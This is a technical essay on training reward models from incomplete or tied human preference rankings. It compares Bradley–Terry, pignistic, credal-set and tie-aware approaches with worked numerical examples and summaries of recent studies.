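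The 2017 paper did not prove consistency for Bradley–Terry, but its experiments suggested that it would hold. It does hold with top-two comparisons, because 1/(S − θ) always increases with θ, but later evidence shows that it does not hold in general. In *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*, Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026) simulated Plackett–Luce rankings of 15 items in which people revealed the order of their top three and of their bottom three. They chose this pattern because users tend to give feedback on things they like or dislike a lot. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pairs failed to find the correct order, even with millions of ballots.

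A likely reason is that strong items are mostly compared near the top, where coarsening shrinks the gaps, while weak items are mostly compared near the bottom, where it doesn't. Bradley–Terry has to fit both sets of comparisons on one scale. PIRATE, the algorithm Migali and colleagues propose, avoids this by using only which item wins each pair more often and then chaining those results together. It was the only one of the four methods they tested that recovered the order. But PIRATE outputs a ranking, not rewards, so it can't directly replace a reward model.

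### Why the size of the gaps matters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true if a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, because any change to the rewards that preserves their order leads to the same choice.

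But the size of the gaps matters when developers train a language model on the rewards, because at the optimum the odds of one response over another grow by a factor of exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to produce each of the three responses, and β = 0.5:

| Response | True reward | Reward fitted to top-two data | Probability after training on true rewards | Probability after training on fitted rewards |
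|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.15 | 88.3% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 7.9% |

The fitted rewards have the right order, but they make the worst response about 18 times more likely. Changing β can't fully correct this, because coarsening leaves 89% of the gap between responses 1 and 2 but only 15% of the gap between responses 2 and 3.

Wrong gaps between rewards can reverse which behaviour earns the higher average reward. Suppose one way of answering always produces response 2, while another produces response 1 half the time and response 3 the other half. Under the true rewards, the first averages 1.61 and the second 1.32. Under the fitted rewards, the first averages 0.24 and the second 0.58, so training on them would favour the less consistent way of answering.

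Benchmarks that check only whether the best response gets the highest score can miss this problem. Thies and colleagues examined reward models from RewardBench2, a benchmark in which a model scores four candidate responses. They converted the scores to probabilities with Plackett–Luce and measured calibration, or how closely these probabilities match actual frequencies. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on fine-tuning for future work.

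The consistency theorems are also less reassuring for reward models than for elections or product rankings, because they assume that the same items are compared many times. Sun and colleagues point out that reward-modelling datasets usually compare each response only once, so the model has to predict rewards from features that responses share. In public arenas, by contrast, about 130 language models had been in more than 26,000 comparisons each, on average. With one comparison per response, there is no majority for coarsening to preserve, and any pattern in what annotators leave out affects which features the model learns to reward. For example, if annotators often skip long responses they dislike, the remaining comparisons will overstate how much they like long responses.

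## Does the answer change when the same ballot is described differently?

For a single pair of responses, equal division always gives each order a probability of 1/2. With three or more responses, the same ballot can get different labels depending on which outcomes share the mass.

Suppose an annotator sees responses A, B and C and says only that A beats B. Three complete rankings fit this ballot: ABC, ACB and CAB. If they share the mass equally, A has a 2/3 chance of being the best response, because it comes first in two of the three. But a developer could list the possible winners instead, as Surugue and Destercke do for plurality elections. B can't win, so A and C get 1/2 each. Listing the two possible orders of A and C also gives A 1/2. These are all probabilities of the same event, because once A has beaten B, it is the best response exactly when it also beats C.

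### The effect on rewards

On the ranking frame, the Bradley–Terry loss gets a soft label of 2/3 for A over C, a pair nobody compared. Taken alone, that label calls for a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. C also gets 2/3 against B, because it ranks higher in ACB and CAB. Fitting all three pairs together gives larger gaps, because A's certain win over B pushes A up and B down:

| Labels used | A over B | A over C | C over B | Fitted r_A − r_C | Fitted r_A − r_B |
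|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking frame | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| Pair frame | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| Recorded comparison only | 1 | None | None | Undetermined | No limit |

Labels of 1/2 still leave A well ahead of C. They also reduce the gap between A and B, the only pair the annotator compared.

### Is a win over B evidence about C?

The best argument for 2/3 is that it is often the correct probability. Suppose one language model generated all three responses by random sampling, and the annotator has a strict ranking in mind. Before anyone reads the responses, each is equally likely to take each place. A has a 1/3 chance of being best and a 1/2 chance of beating B, so once we learn that it beat B, its chance of being best is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. This is true however much the responses differ in quality. *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (2018) gives this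 kind of inference, from some comparisons to the chances of others, as the main reason for counting completions. Lawrence Shepp proved in 1982 that if a ballot leaves A, B and C unordered and all its completions are equally likely, learning that A beats B can't lower A's chance of beating C.

The best argument against 2/3 is that the label depends on how many losing responses were shown. If A beats k responses and nobody compares it with C, A ranks above C in (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the completions. Suppose the developer adds eight near-copies of B, and the annotator ranks A above all nine. The label for A over C rises from 2/3 to 10/11, and the implied reward gap rises from 0.69 to 2.30, even though beating nine copies of one bad answer is hardly better evidence than beating it once.

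Both arguments can be right, because they assume different things about where the responses came from, which the ballot doesn't record. Nine independent samples that all lose to A are good evidence that A is unusually strong, but nine copies of the same response are not. If C came from a much better model, even 2/3 is too high.

A label of 2/3 also risks using the same evidence twice. A reward model already learns from A's win over B and applies what it learned to C through the features the responses share. The label may therefore be wrong for training, even when 2/3 is the right bet, because it counts that win again as if it were a separate observation.

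### Longer lists

Suppose a ballot over n responses contains only one comparison, A above B. On the ranking frame, half of all rankings put A above B. A comes first in 1/n of all rankings, and each of those puts A above B, so its chance of being best is (1/n)/(1/2) = 2/n. On the winner frame, the comparison rules out only B, so A's chance is 1/(n − 1).

| Responses | A is best, ranking frame | A is best, winner frame |
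|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.125 |

The ranking frame makes A twice as likely to be best as any response the annotator didn't mention, while the winner frame makes them equally likely. A's pairwise label against each unmentioned response stays at 2/3 however long the list is.

The problem doesn't arise when an annotator picks a favourite or gives a top-k list and the remaining responses all rank below it. Every order of those remaining responses appears equally often among the completions, so any two of them get probability 1/2 against each other on both the ranking frame and the pair frame.

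The label of 0.65 for the ten annotators is therefore the same on both frames if the three who left A and B unranked each picked another response as the best, but it changes if they compared A with another response. If all three said only that A beats a response D, the ranking frame gives A two thirds of their mass, which raises the label to 0.70 and the reward gap from 0.62 to 0.85. If they said only that D beats A, the label falls to 0.60 and the reward gap to 0.41.

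### Life on Mars

Denœux shows how equal division can go wrong with an investor who has no idea which of three economic scenarios will occur. These are the payoffs of the two investments with the highest averages:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Average with scenario 1 split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| Investment 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41.0 | 36.25 |

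Investment 4 has the higher average. Now the investor splits scenario 1 into a version with life on Mars and a version without. Life on Mars doesn't affect the payoffs, but scenario 1 now counts twice, so investment 2 has the higher average. If the investor then learns that there is no life on Mars, the list returns to three scenarios and investment 4 is best again.

The ranking frame does something similar with A and C. It splits "A beats C" into two rankings, ABC and ACB, depending on where B ranks, but leaves "C beats A" as one ranking, CAB. A defender of 2/3 can reply that B's position is more relevant than Mars, because the annotator's only comparison involved B.

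Splitting outcomes more finely can change the label. If a developer divides "A beats C" into j cases and "C beats A" into k cases, A's share of a ballot that doesn't rank the two is j/(j + k). Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, showed that across all refinements of a frame (all ways of splitting its outcomes into finer ones), the pignistic expectation ranges between the lower and upper expectations. For the ten annotators, suitable splits give labels anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, the same range as the credal set.

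Denœux concludes that the pignistic rule only appears to have no adjustable parameter. Changing the frame can shift its result across the same range as changing α, the weight on the worst case in the Hurwicz rule. He calls the choice of frame "a critical design issue, which is often overlooked".

### Choosing what to bet on

Smets accepts Wilson's result, but says a person must choose a betting frame, a list of outcomes on which they could place separate stakes, before calculating any probabilities. If the stakes on two outcomes must always be equal, the two count as one. The frame therefore doesn't split outcomes by whether there is life on Mars, because no investment pays differently depending on that.

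One of Smets's examples has the same structure as the ballot with A, B and C. A guard at a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms and reads in the manual that one circuit is in one of two states and another is in one of three. Knowing nothing else, the guard assigns a betting probability of 1/2 to the first state of the first circuit and 1/3 to the first state of the second. The guard then reads on the next page that these two states always occur together. A Bayesian would have to change at least one of the numbers and has no obvious way to choose which. Smets's guard keeps both, because the belief in each state is still zero and only the betting frames differ. Likewise, "C beats A" has a probability of 1/2 among the two orders and 1/3 among the three completions.

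In reward modelling, the loss function is a natural way to choose the frame, because it sets the penalty for each outcome. If a developer trains on A and C as a separate pair, ABC and ACB give the same loss, so they merge into one outcome and the label is 1/2. A Plackett–Luce loss on full rankings differs between them, so the ranking frame is appropriate and A gets 2/3. If the developer uses the rewards only to select the best response, the relevant outcomes are the possible winners, and A gets 1/2.

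This doesn't settle the question when all the pairs from one prompt stay together in training, as they do at OpenAI. The label is 1/2 if each pair is treated separately, but 2/3 if the batch is treated as a whole, because ABC and ACB order B and C differently and so have different total losses. Since the batch loss is the sum of the pairwise losses, the training program gives no reason to prefer either description.

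The frame can also affect predictions without changing the label. Surugue and Destercke divide mass among election scores. For the ten annotators, that gives 1/4 to each of the four possible scores, from 5–5 to 8–2. If we instead divide the mass equally among the eight ways the three silent annotators could vote, the chance of a 5–5 tie is 1/8. A's expected share is 0.65 in both cases, but the chance of a tie matters in strategic voting, where one vote can decide the winner.

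Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, remove the dependence on the frame by adding prior probabilities for the outcomes. Splitting an outcome then splits its prior probability, so the total stays the same. If all six rankings of A, B and C start with equal probability, A's chance of beating C is 2/3 on every frame. But someone has to choose the prior, which Smets wanted to avoid.

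A reward model could itself supply the prior. For the ten annotators, a developer could divide the undecided 0.3 in proportion to the current label, recalculate the label, and repeat. The label settles at 5/7, the same value the developer would get by leaving out the undecided annotators' ballots.

### Intervals and likelihoods

Refining a frame doesn't change the lower and upper probabilities that a mass function assigns to an event. The lower and upper probabilities that A beats C are 0 and 1 on the ranking frame, because the completions include both orders, and they are the same on the pair frame. However, such a wide interval doesn't help the developer choose between A and C.

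Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, whose work Denœux reviews, required similar stability for choices made in complete ignorance. Under one of their axioms, deleting a duplicate state, such as one version of scenario 1, must not change which options are best. Together with three other axioms and some regularity conditions, it leads to the same conclusion as Jaffray's dominance axiom, that only each option's worst and best payoffs matter. That again rules out equal division but not the Hurwicz rule.

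Lower probabilities can still depend on the frame if the modeller derives the masses from partly known frequencies. Suppose, adapting an example from Smets, that exactly half of the annotators think A is the best response and the other half all favour the same alternative, which is either B or C. The belief that a random annotator favours A is 1/2 on a frame that distinguishes only A from everything else, but Smets's method gives 1/3 on a frame with all three responses. The pignistic probability is 1/2 on both frames, so in this case it is more stable than the lower probability.

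Fitting only the recorded comparisons avoids the problem for the ballot "A beats B", because C's reward cancels out of the Plackett–Luce likelihood. Splitting an outcome makes no difference, because the probabilities of its parts add up to the probability of the whole.

### Counting completions

A developer calculates a label on the ranking frame by counting the completions that put A above C and dividing by the total number of completions. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting completions is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* proves that the problem is just as hard when no item both wins and loses a stated comparison.

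The lists that annotators rank are short enough for exact counting. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) describes a standard method that removes each item that could come first, counts the possible orders of the rest, and adds up the results. If the responses are A, B and C and the ballot is "A beats B", either A or C could come first. Removing A leaves two possible orders of B and C, and removing C leaves one order of A and B, for a total of three. Storing the count for each subset of responses avoids repeated work. Nine responses, the most that OpenAI's labelers ranked at once, have 362,880 possible rankings but only 512 subsets.

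The same method can calculate the Plackett–Luce probability of any incomplete ranking. At each step, the program multiplies the result for the remaining responses by the probability of choosing the removed response first.

The number of steps grows roughly as n × 2ⁿ, so long lists are harder. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) reduces the exponential part to about 1.791ⁿ, using techniques developed with help from Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT. For 40 responses, that part falls from about 1.1 trillion to 13 billion. Oka's method still needs exponential memory. *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems* (Kozma and Tan, 2026) gives a slower method that avoids this. Its running time grows as about 2.829ⁿ, compared with 4ⁿ for the earlier low-memory approach.

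Developers can also estimate the label by randomly sampling completions of the ranking, and *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) surveys ways to do this. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of a pairwise label is at most 0.016, about a tenth of the difference between 1/2 and 2/3.

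## What it means when an annotator leaves a pair unranked

A label of 1/2 for an unranked pair assumes something about why the annotator left it unranked. There are at least four possible reasons:

- **Never judged:** the annotator didn't compare the two responses, perhaps because the task only asked for a favourite.
- **Unsure:** the annotator has a preference but doubts it, as when two medical answers conflict and they can't tell which is right.
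- **Equally good:** the annotator compared the responses and found no difference that matters.
- **Incomparable:** the responses are good in different ways, and neither seems better overall.

Annotation tools often merge different reasons for leaving a pair unranked. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt that tells an AI judge to answer "D" both when two outputs are equally good and when it can't decide. *RSI Arena* (2026) counts both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Zhang, Bouadi and Martin's method does separate "equally good" from "incomparable", but it requires people to report them separately.

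### Unknown answers and answers that are sets

*Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* (Couso and Dubois, 2014) distinguishes two uses of a set. An epistemic set lists the candidates for one unknown true answer, such as the years in which a president might have been born. An ontic set, such as the languages a person speaks, is itself the answer, so no single member is the true one.

The distinction affects calculations. Suppose we want to rule out Chinese. If each set lists the languages a person speaks, we remove everyone whose set includes Chinese. If each set lists the candidates for a person's unknown native language, we remove only Chinese from the set and keep everyone who has another candidate.

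The two-order frame used for the ten annotators is epistemic, because it takes "either" to mean that one of the two orders is true but unknown. This suits an annotator who is unsure which response is better. If the annotator finds the responses equally good or incomparable, there is no hidden order, and splitting the mass records half a preference for each response when the annotator prefers neither.

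Kreiss and Augustin (2021), in *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*, analysed the same people both ways. Before the 2021 German federal election, the polling firm Civey let respondents name every party they were still considering. A week before the vote, 533 of 4,730 people named more than one. On the ontic view, hesitating between the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens is a political position of its own. Kreiss and Augustin found that people over 65 were relatively unlikely to hold it, but relatively likely to have settled on the SPD.

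A forecast needs the epistemic view, since each person can vote for only one party. Kreiss and Augustin compared leaving out undecided voters, assuming they would choose among their remaining parties as decided voters with similar characteristics did, and reporting the full range of possible results. They also narrowed the range by assuming that between 20% and 80% of each undecided group would choose any given party. For the ten annotators, the 20–80% assumption would narrow the interval from 0.5–0.8 to 0.56–0.74, which still includes both the pignistic label and the 5/7 obtained by leaving out the incomplete ballots. These assumptions about people's final choices can't be tested with the poll alone.

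Some questions can be answered without assuming how an undecided person would choose. A voter torn between the SPD and the Greens counts as a certain vote for a coalition that contains both. Similarly, an annotator who can't rank A and B but puts both above C provides two firm comparisons, A over C and B over C.

### The ten annotators under each reading

| Why three annotators left the pair unranked | Treatment | Reward gap | Position it favours |
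|---|---|---|---|
| Never judged | Leave the ballots out | 0.92 | Fit only the comparisons made |
| Unsure | Allow every possible vote | 0 to 1.39 | Keep the credal set |
| Equally good | Model ties as a third outcome | 0.69 or 0.92 | Fit what annotators reported, including ties |
| Incomparable | Score each quality separately | No single value | None, though a credal set comes closest |

The first row still requires that the annotator's decision to skip the pair was unrelated to which response they would have preferred. In the last row, using a credal set at least avoids inventing an order, but the set has to represent several permissible judgements, as Levi proposed, rather than ignorance of one true judgement.

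The third row has two values because there are two standard models of ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, people can't detect small differences, so an annotator picks a response only if it seems better by more than a threshold, ln θ. If this threshold and the reward gap d are both ln 2, or about 0.69, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which match the ten ballots exactly.

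Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare this with a 1970 model by Davidson. His model keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equal to exp(d) and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. It also fits the ten ballots exactly, but with a gap of ln(5/2), or 0.92. Leaving the ties out gives the same gap, so two different readings of the ties can produce the same number. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, describes a similar coincidence in comparisons of interval-valued data.

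We can't determine which tie model is right from one pair of responses, because each model has two adjustable numbers and the ballots supply only two independent proportions. We could with more pairs, because the models that fit the ten ballots make different predictions about other pairs. If one response in another pair wins 20 times as often as the other, Rao and Kupper's model, with the same tie parameter, predicts that 11% of the votes on that pair will be ties, and Davidson's predicts 17%.

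Fixing the tie parameter in advance also changes the result. Chen and colleagues assume that equally matched responses tie half the time, which gives a gap of 0.90 for the ten ballots under Rao and Kupper's model and 1.24 under Davidson's. Equal responses would be expected to tie five times in ten, so having only three ties counts as evidence of a difference.

The pignistic label is close to correct if the responses are equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* assumes that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model but must pick a winner, so they choose at random when they see a tie. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model then learns the label we get by splitting ties equally. For the ten annotators, the fitted gap is 0.62 instead of the true 0.69. The error grows when ties are common. For example, if θ is 5, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.30. The pignistic label therefore predicts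 forced choices correctly but understates the reward gaps behind them.

### Experiments with tie models

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* tested this in a simulation with known rewards. One reward model treated ties as a third outcome, and the other received a random winner for each tie, which on average amounts to a label of 0.5. The tie-aware model's reward gaps were closer to the true gaps, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. This is the most direct comparison with the pignistic label, but it favoured the tie-aware model because the simulated annotators followed that model.

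The other experiments used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has over 160,000 comparisons and no ties. The first corrected the reward gaps on the assumption that some recorded wins were really ties. With a small language model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a larger one, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's responses in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons they decided.

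The team then used two language models to label ties in the dataset. Llama found 847 and Qwen found 3,553, so the two disagreed about what counts as a tie. A tie-aware version of DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and it won clearly when every pair was tied. That last result is weaker evidence for the tie-aware version than it seems, because DPO starts from a reference model for which every reward gap is zero. A tie gives no reason to change that, so a tie-aware model trained only on ties should stay as it was. The result therefore suggests that training on tied pairs as if they were clear wins does harm, not that the tie-aware model learned anything from the ties.

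Chen and colleagues reached a similar result on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the trained models worse. Adding them to the Rao–Kupper and Davidson variants of DPO did not, and including ties kept the models closer to their starting point. However, these ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show what people mean when they decline to choose.

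### Ties in public arenas

Arena votes come from people, though they are about models as well as individual responses. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* used four rating systems to predict votes on three arena datasets, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings raised each system's average accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3%, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

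The study also used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but the similarity of the two models' own ratings had little effect. If two models answer an easy question correctly, their answers may be equally good even though one model is much better overall. This is a reason to ignore draws when ranking models, but not necessarily when training a reward model, which scores each response to a particular prompt.

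*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* seems to contradict this. It finds that ties are much more common between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its estimated margin. Both findings could hold if the prompt explains most of the variation between individual votes, while the models have a smaller effect that shows up in averages over many prompts.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that voters declared ties more often when the models were related. They did so in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes of the same generation, against 35% between unrelated models. Pairs with more similar wording also tied more often. If most ties meant "incomparable", we might expect more of them between very different responses. The results therefore favour "equally good" as the explanation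 for the extra ties, but they don't explain why voters declared ties in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models.

When voters did choose between related models, their votes were more one-sided than the models' overall scores implied. When Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties, the log-odds for models of different sizes were 1.26 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicted. When they counted each tie as half a win, the ratio was only 1.10, so dividing ties equally hid much of the effect. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) likewise found that a single tie parameter can't describe every pair of models, and lets the parameter vary by pair.

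A "both are bad" vote raises a different problem because it rates both answers as poor without ranking them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked votes on models that did not change. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among votes from the same person on the same pair. But across the whole dataset in 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat.

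Equal division would turn this change in standards into a change in rewards. Suppose the better model wins 70% of decisive votes and ties stay at 18.7%. As "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the pignistic reward gap falls from 0.54 to 0.47. If the developer leaves out the "both are bad" votes but still splits ordinary ties equally, the gap only falls from 0.64 to 0.62. If the developer leaves out the ties too, the gap stays at 0.85. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) makes better use of the "both are bad" votes by extending Rao and Kupper's model with an imaginary bad model that has a fixed score, so that "both are bad" becomes more likely when both real models score low. The scores then carry some information about absolute quality, which Bradley–Terry scores can't.

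An AI judge's tie may mean something different from a human annotator's. In *GenArena* (2026), an AI judge comparing generated images was allowed to declare ties, and did so in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. If AI judges label the data, a developer may learn more by making them choose.

### Priorities that conflict

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people who have several priorities and can't always trade them off. For each comparison, the model adds up the evidence for A and for B separately. If the combined total is small, the person is indifferent. If it is large but the two sides nearly balance, the person is conflicted.

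Suppose an annotator cares equally about accuracy and kindness, so each has a weight of 0.5:

| Pair | A's advantage in accuracy | B's advantage in kindness | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Conflicted |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | Indifferent |

The difference in evidence is 0.05 for both pairs, so Bradley–Terry gives A the same chance of winning each. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which people are never indifferent or conflicted and can judge each case on its own by every priority.

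Even unlimited pairwise comparisons can't reveal how much weight a person gives to some priorities. Suppose someone is dividing two goods between Ann and Bob and wants each to get one. Whether the first good should go to Ann or Bob depends on who gets the second, so if we ask only about the first good, the reasons on each side cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that removing such a priority leaves the pattern of pairwise answers unchanged, apart from how noisy they are. If the person cares a great deal about equality and a little about Ann, who is family, a standard learner would conclude that only family matters and give Ann both goods.

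An annotator who wants an assistant to treat political views fairly across many conversations may have the same problem, because no one can judge this from a single pair of responses. None of the three positions can solve it, because it would arise even if annotators ranked every pair.

There is some evidence that people do feel conflicted. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each compared three pairs of possible kidney recipients. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews. In 8 interviews, these signs appeared on at least two of the three comparisons. These were life-and-death choices, so indecision may be less common when people compare chatbot responses.

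Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model, and its decisions lost an average of 0.5% of the available value when undecided people tossed a coin, 1.1% when they followed their most important decisive priority, and 2.6% when they favoured the option most like themselves. The worst single decisions lost 21%, 17% and 39% respectively. The pignistic method's equal division gives the learner the same average label as coin tosses, so it might also do well on typical cases and badly on a few.

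Letting people report indecision helped much more. At moderate levels of indecision, the error in the estimated priorities after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the learner used these reports. It was 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided answers, and 0.16 when people made forced choices exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. A report of indecision is evidence that the two sides are close or that neither matters much. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. These results count against discarding abstentions, but the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and the learner used the correct model of how they reported it. Real annotators might report indecision to save effort.

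Even if a learner learns equally fast from both kinds of indecision, they affect the finished reward model differently. With a single reward, A must score higher than B, lower than B or the same. Equal scores describe pair 2 fairly, but for pair 1 they hide a trade-off that the annotator couldn't make. A developer could instead train separate rewards for accuracy and kindness and decide openly how to combine them.

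### Asking the silent annotators again

Developers could find out which reading applies by asking the annotators who abstained to pick a reason, with separate options for the four readings and for "both are bad", and then requiring them to choose A or B. If a share f of the three silent annotators chose A, the completed label would be 0.5 + 0.3f. An even split would support the pignistic label of 0.65, while a five-to-two split in favour of A would support leaving their ballots out.

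About 40 abstentions would usually be enough to tell these two splits apart. Few pairs have that many, so a developer would need to combine pairs and count how often abstainers choose the response that other annotators favoured. A separate group of votes should determine the favoured response. Otherwise some responses will be favourites only by luck, and abstainers will seem more evenly split than voters even if their preferences are the same.

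An even split could mean that the annotators guessed, or that they had firm preferences that happened to balance. To distinguish these, the developer could show each pair again later, with the responses in the opposite order. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeated questions as a way to monitor annotators. Random guesses match half the time, so if half the abstainers had firm preferences and the rest guessed, about 75% of the repeated answers would match. Careless annotators are inconsistent too, so the developer should also repeat some pairs that the same people ranked the first time, for comparison.

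Consistent answers don't prove that an annotator had a preference all along. Someone who finds two responses incomparable might always choose the more accurate one when forced. It could help to improve one response just enough for people to notice, then ask again. Someone who found the responses equally good should now choose the improved one, but someone who found them incomparable may still be unable to decide.

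## What experiments with imprecise labels and uncertain rewards have found

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on pignistic labels from incomplete rankings. In the closest experiments, researchers have trained image classifiers on sets of labels, given reward models upper and lower limits, or optimised language models against pessimistic rewards. Most of this work is relevant to the second position, because a credal set is useful in training only if a developer can turn it into rewards.

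### From an interval to a policy

One approach is to train several reward models, each on a different completion of the ballots. Suppose 1,000 annotators split in the same proportions as the ten, with 500 for A, 200 for B and 300 unranked. If the developer fills each unranked ballot by tossing a coin, the label for A will almost always land within 0.02 of 0.65, and all the reward models will learn nearly the same thing. The labels span the full interval from 0.5 to 0.8 only if the abstainers lean the same way within each completion. Across many pairs, that lean has to follow something a reward model can detect. For example, the developer could fill in the ballots for one model as if abstainers prefer the longer response, and for another as if they prefer the shorter one.

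A second approach is to predict a lower and an upper reward for each response. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several models of this kind, gives the resulting bounds on the Bradley–Terry probability:

lower P(A beats B) = σ(lower r_A − upper r_B), upper P(A beats B) = σ(upper r_A − lower r_B).

The developer can then train the language model on the lower rewards, so that it gains little from responses of doubtful quality. The difficulty is that Bradley–Terry rewards are fixed only up to a constant, and lower rewards depend on where zero is. Take two reward models for the ten annotators, one fitted to the label 0.5 and the other to 0.8, so that their reward gaps are 0 and 1.39:

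| Zero point in both models | Range for A | Range for B | Gap between lower rewards | Change in the odds of A, with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response B | 0 to 1.39 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Average of A and B | 0 to 0.69 | −0.69 to 0 | 0.69 | 4 times |
| Response A | 0 | −1.39 to 0 | 1.39 | 16 times |

All three rows give the same Bradley–Terry bounds, 0.5 and 0.8, but they lead to very different language models.

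The bounds also go wrong if the two models have different zero points. Adding 2 to both of the second model's rewards in the middle row leaves its preferences unchanged but widens the bounds to 0.21 and 0.94. *RewardUQ* guards against this with a penalty that keeps rewards close to zero, and notes that people often overlook this step. It is safer to calculate the gap between A and B within each model before taking the smallest and largest gaps.

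### More data narrows only some intervals

Reward intervals can come from having few comparisons or from having many abstentions. Only the first kind shrinks as a developer collects more ballots.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build intervals of the first kind. For each new input, their method looks for similar training examples and adds up how much evidence they provide for each class. It then keeps every distribution p that satisfies

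KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e,

where p̂ is the distribution of classes among the similar examples, e is the total evidence, KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and α sets how well p must explain the evidence compared with p̂. If each vote counts as one unit of evidence and α is 0.15, roughly the usual 95% confidence level, the two kinds of interval behave like this:

| Prefer A | Prefer B | Unranked | Interval from limited data | Interval from abstentions |
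|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.35 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.60 to 0.81 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| 500 | 200 | 300 | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.80 |

The limited-data interval closes in on 5/7 because it describes only people who are willing to choose.

Under the usual logarithmic loss, cautious training minimizes the worst-case loss by predicting the value in the interval closest to 0.5. With limited-data intervals, that prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.68 as more annotators vote. With the abstention interval, it stays at 0.50 however many people vote, so A and B get equal rewards even though A has two and a half times as many supporters.

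Löhr and colleagues add further caution by minimising the average of the largest losses instead of the average of all losses. In one of their examples, two classes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the method predicts only 0.61 for the first. They report that it avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning with little loss of average performance. In a reward model, however, this extra caution would shrink the gaps between rewards even if every annotator had voted.

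*RewardUQ* also measures the uncertainty that comes from limited data. It compares four methods: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian method that adds a single linear layer to a fixed language model. The main experiments trained on about 62,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores a good response above a bad one. No method was best in every case. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and the methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained for reward modelling.

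The intervals looked well calibrated, with errors below 0.01. But this measure only penalises a lower bound that is too high or an upper bound that is too low, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and how often the model is right when they don't.

Pignistic labels could mislead a developer who uses the Bayesian method. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty depends on which responses people compared, not on how they voted. If a developer enters an unranked pair as a comparison labelled 0.5, the interval narrows as much as it would after a real vote. The model's estimate for a pair that nobody could judge would then look reliable.

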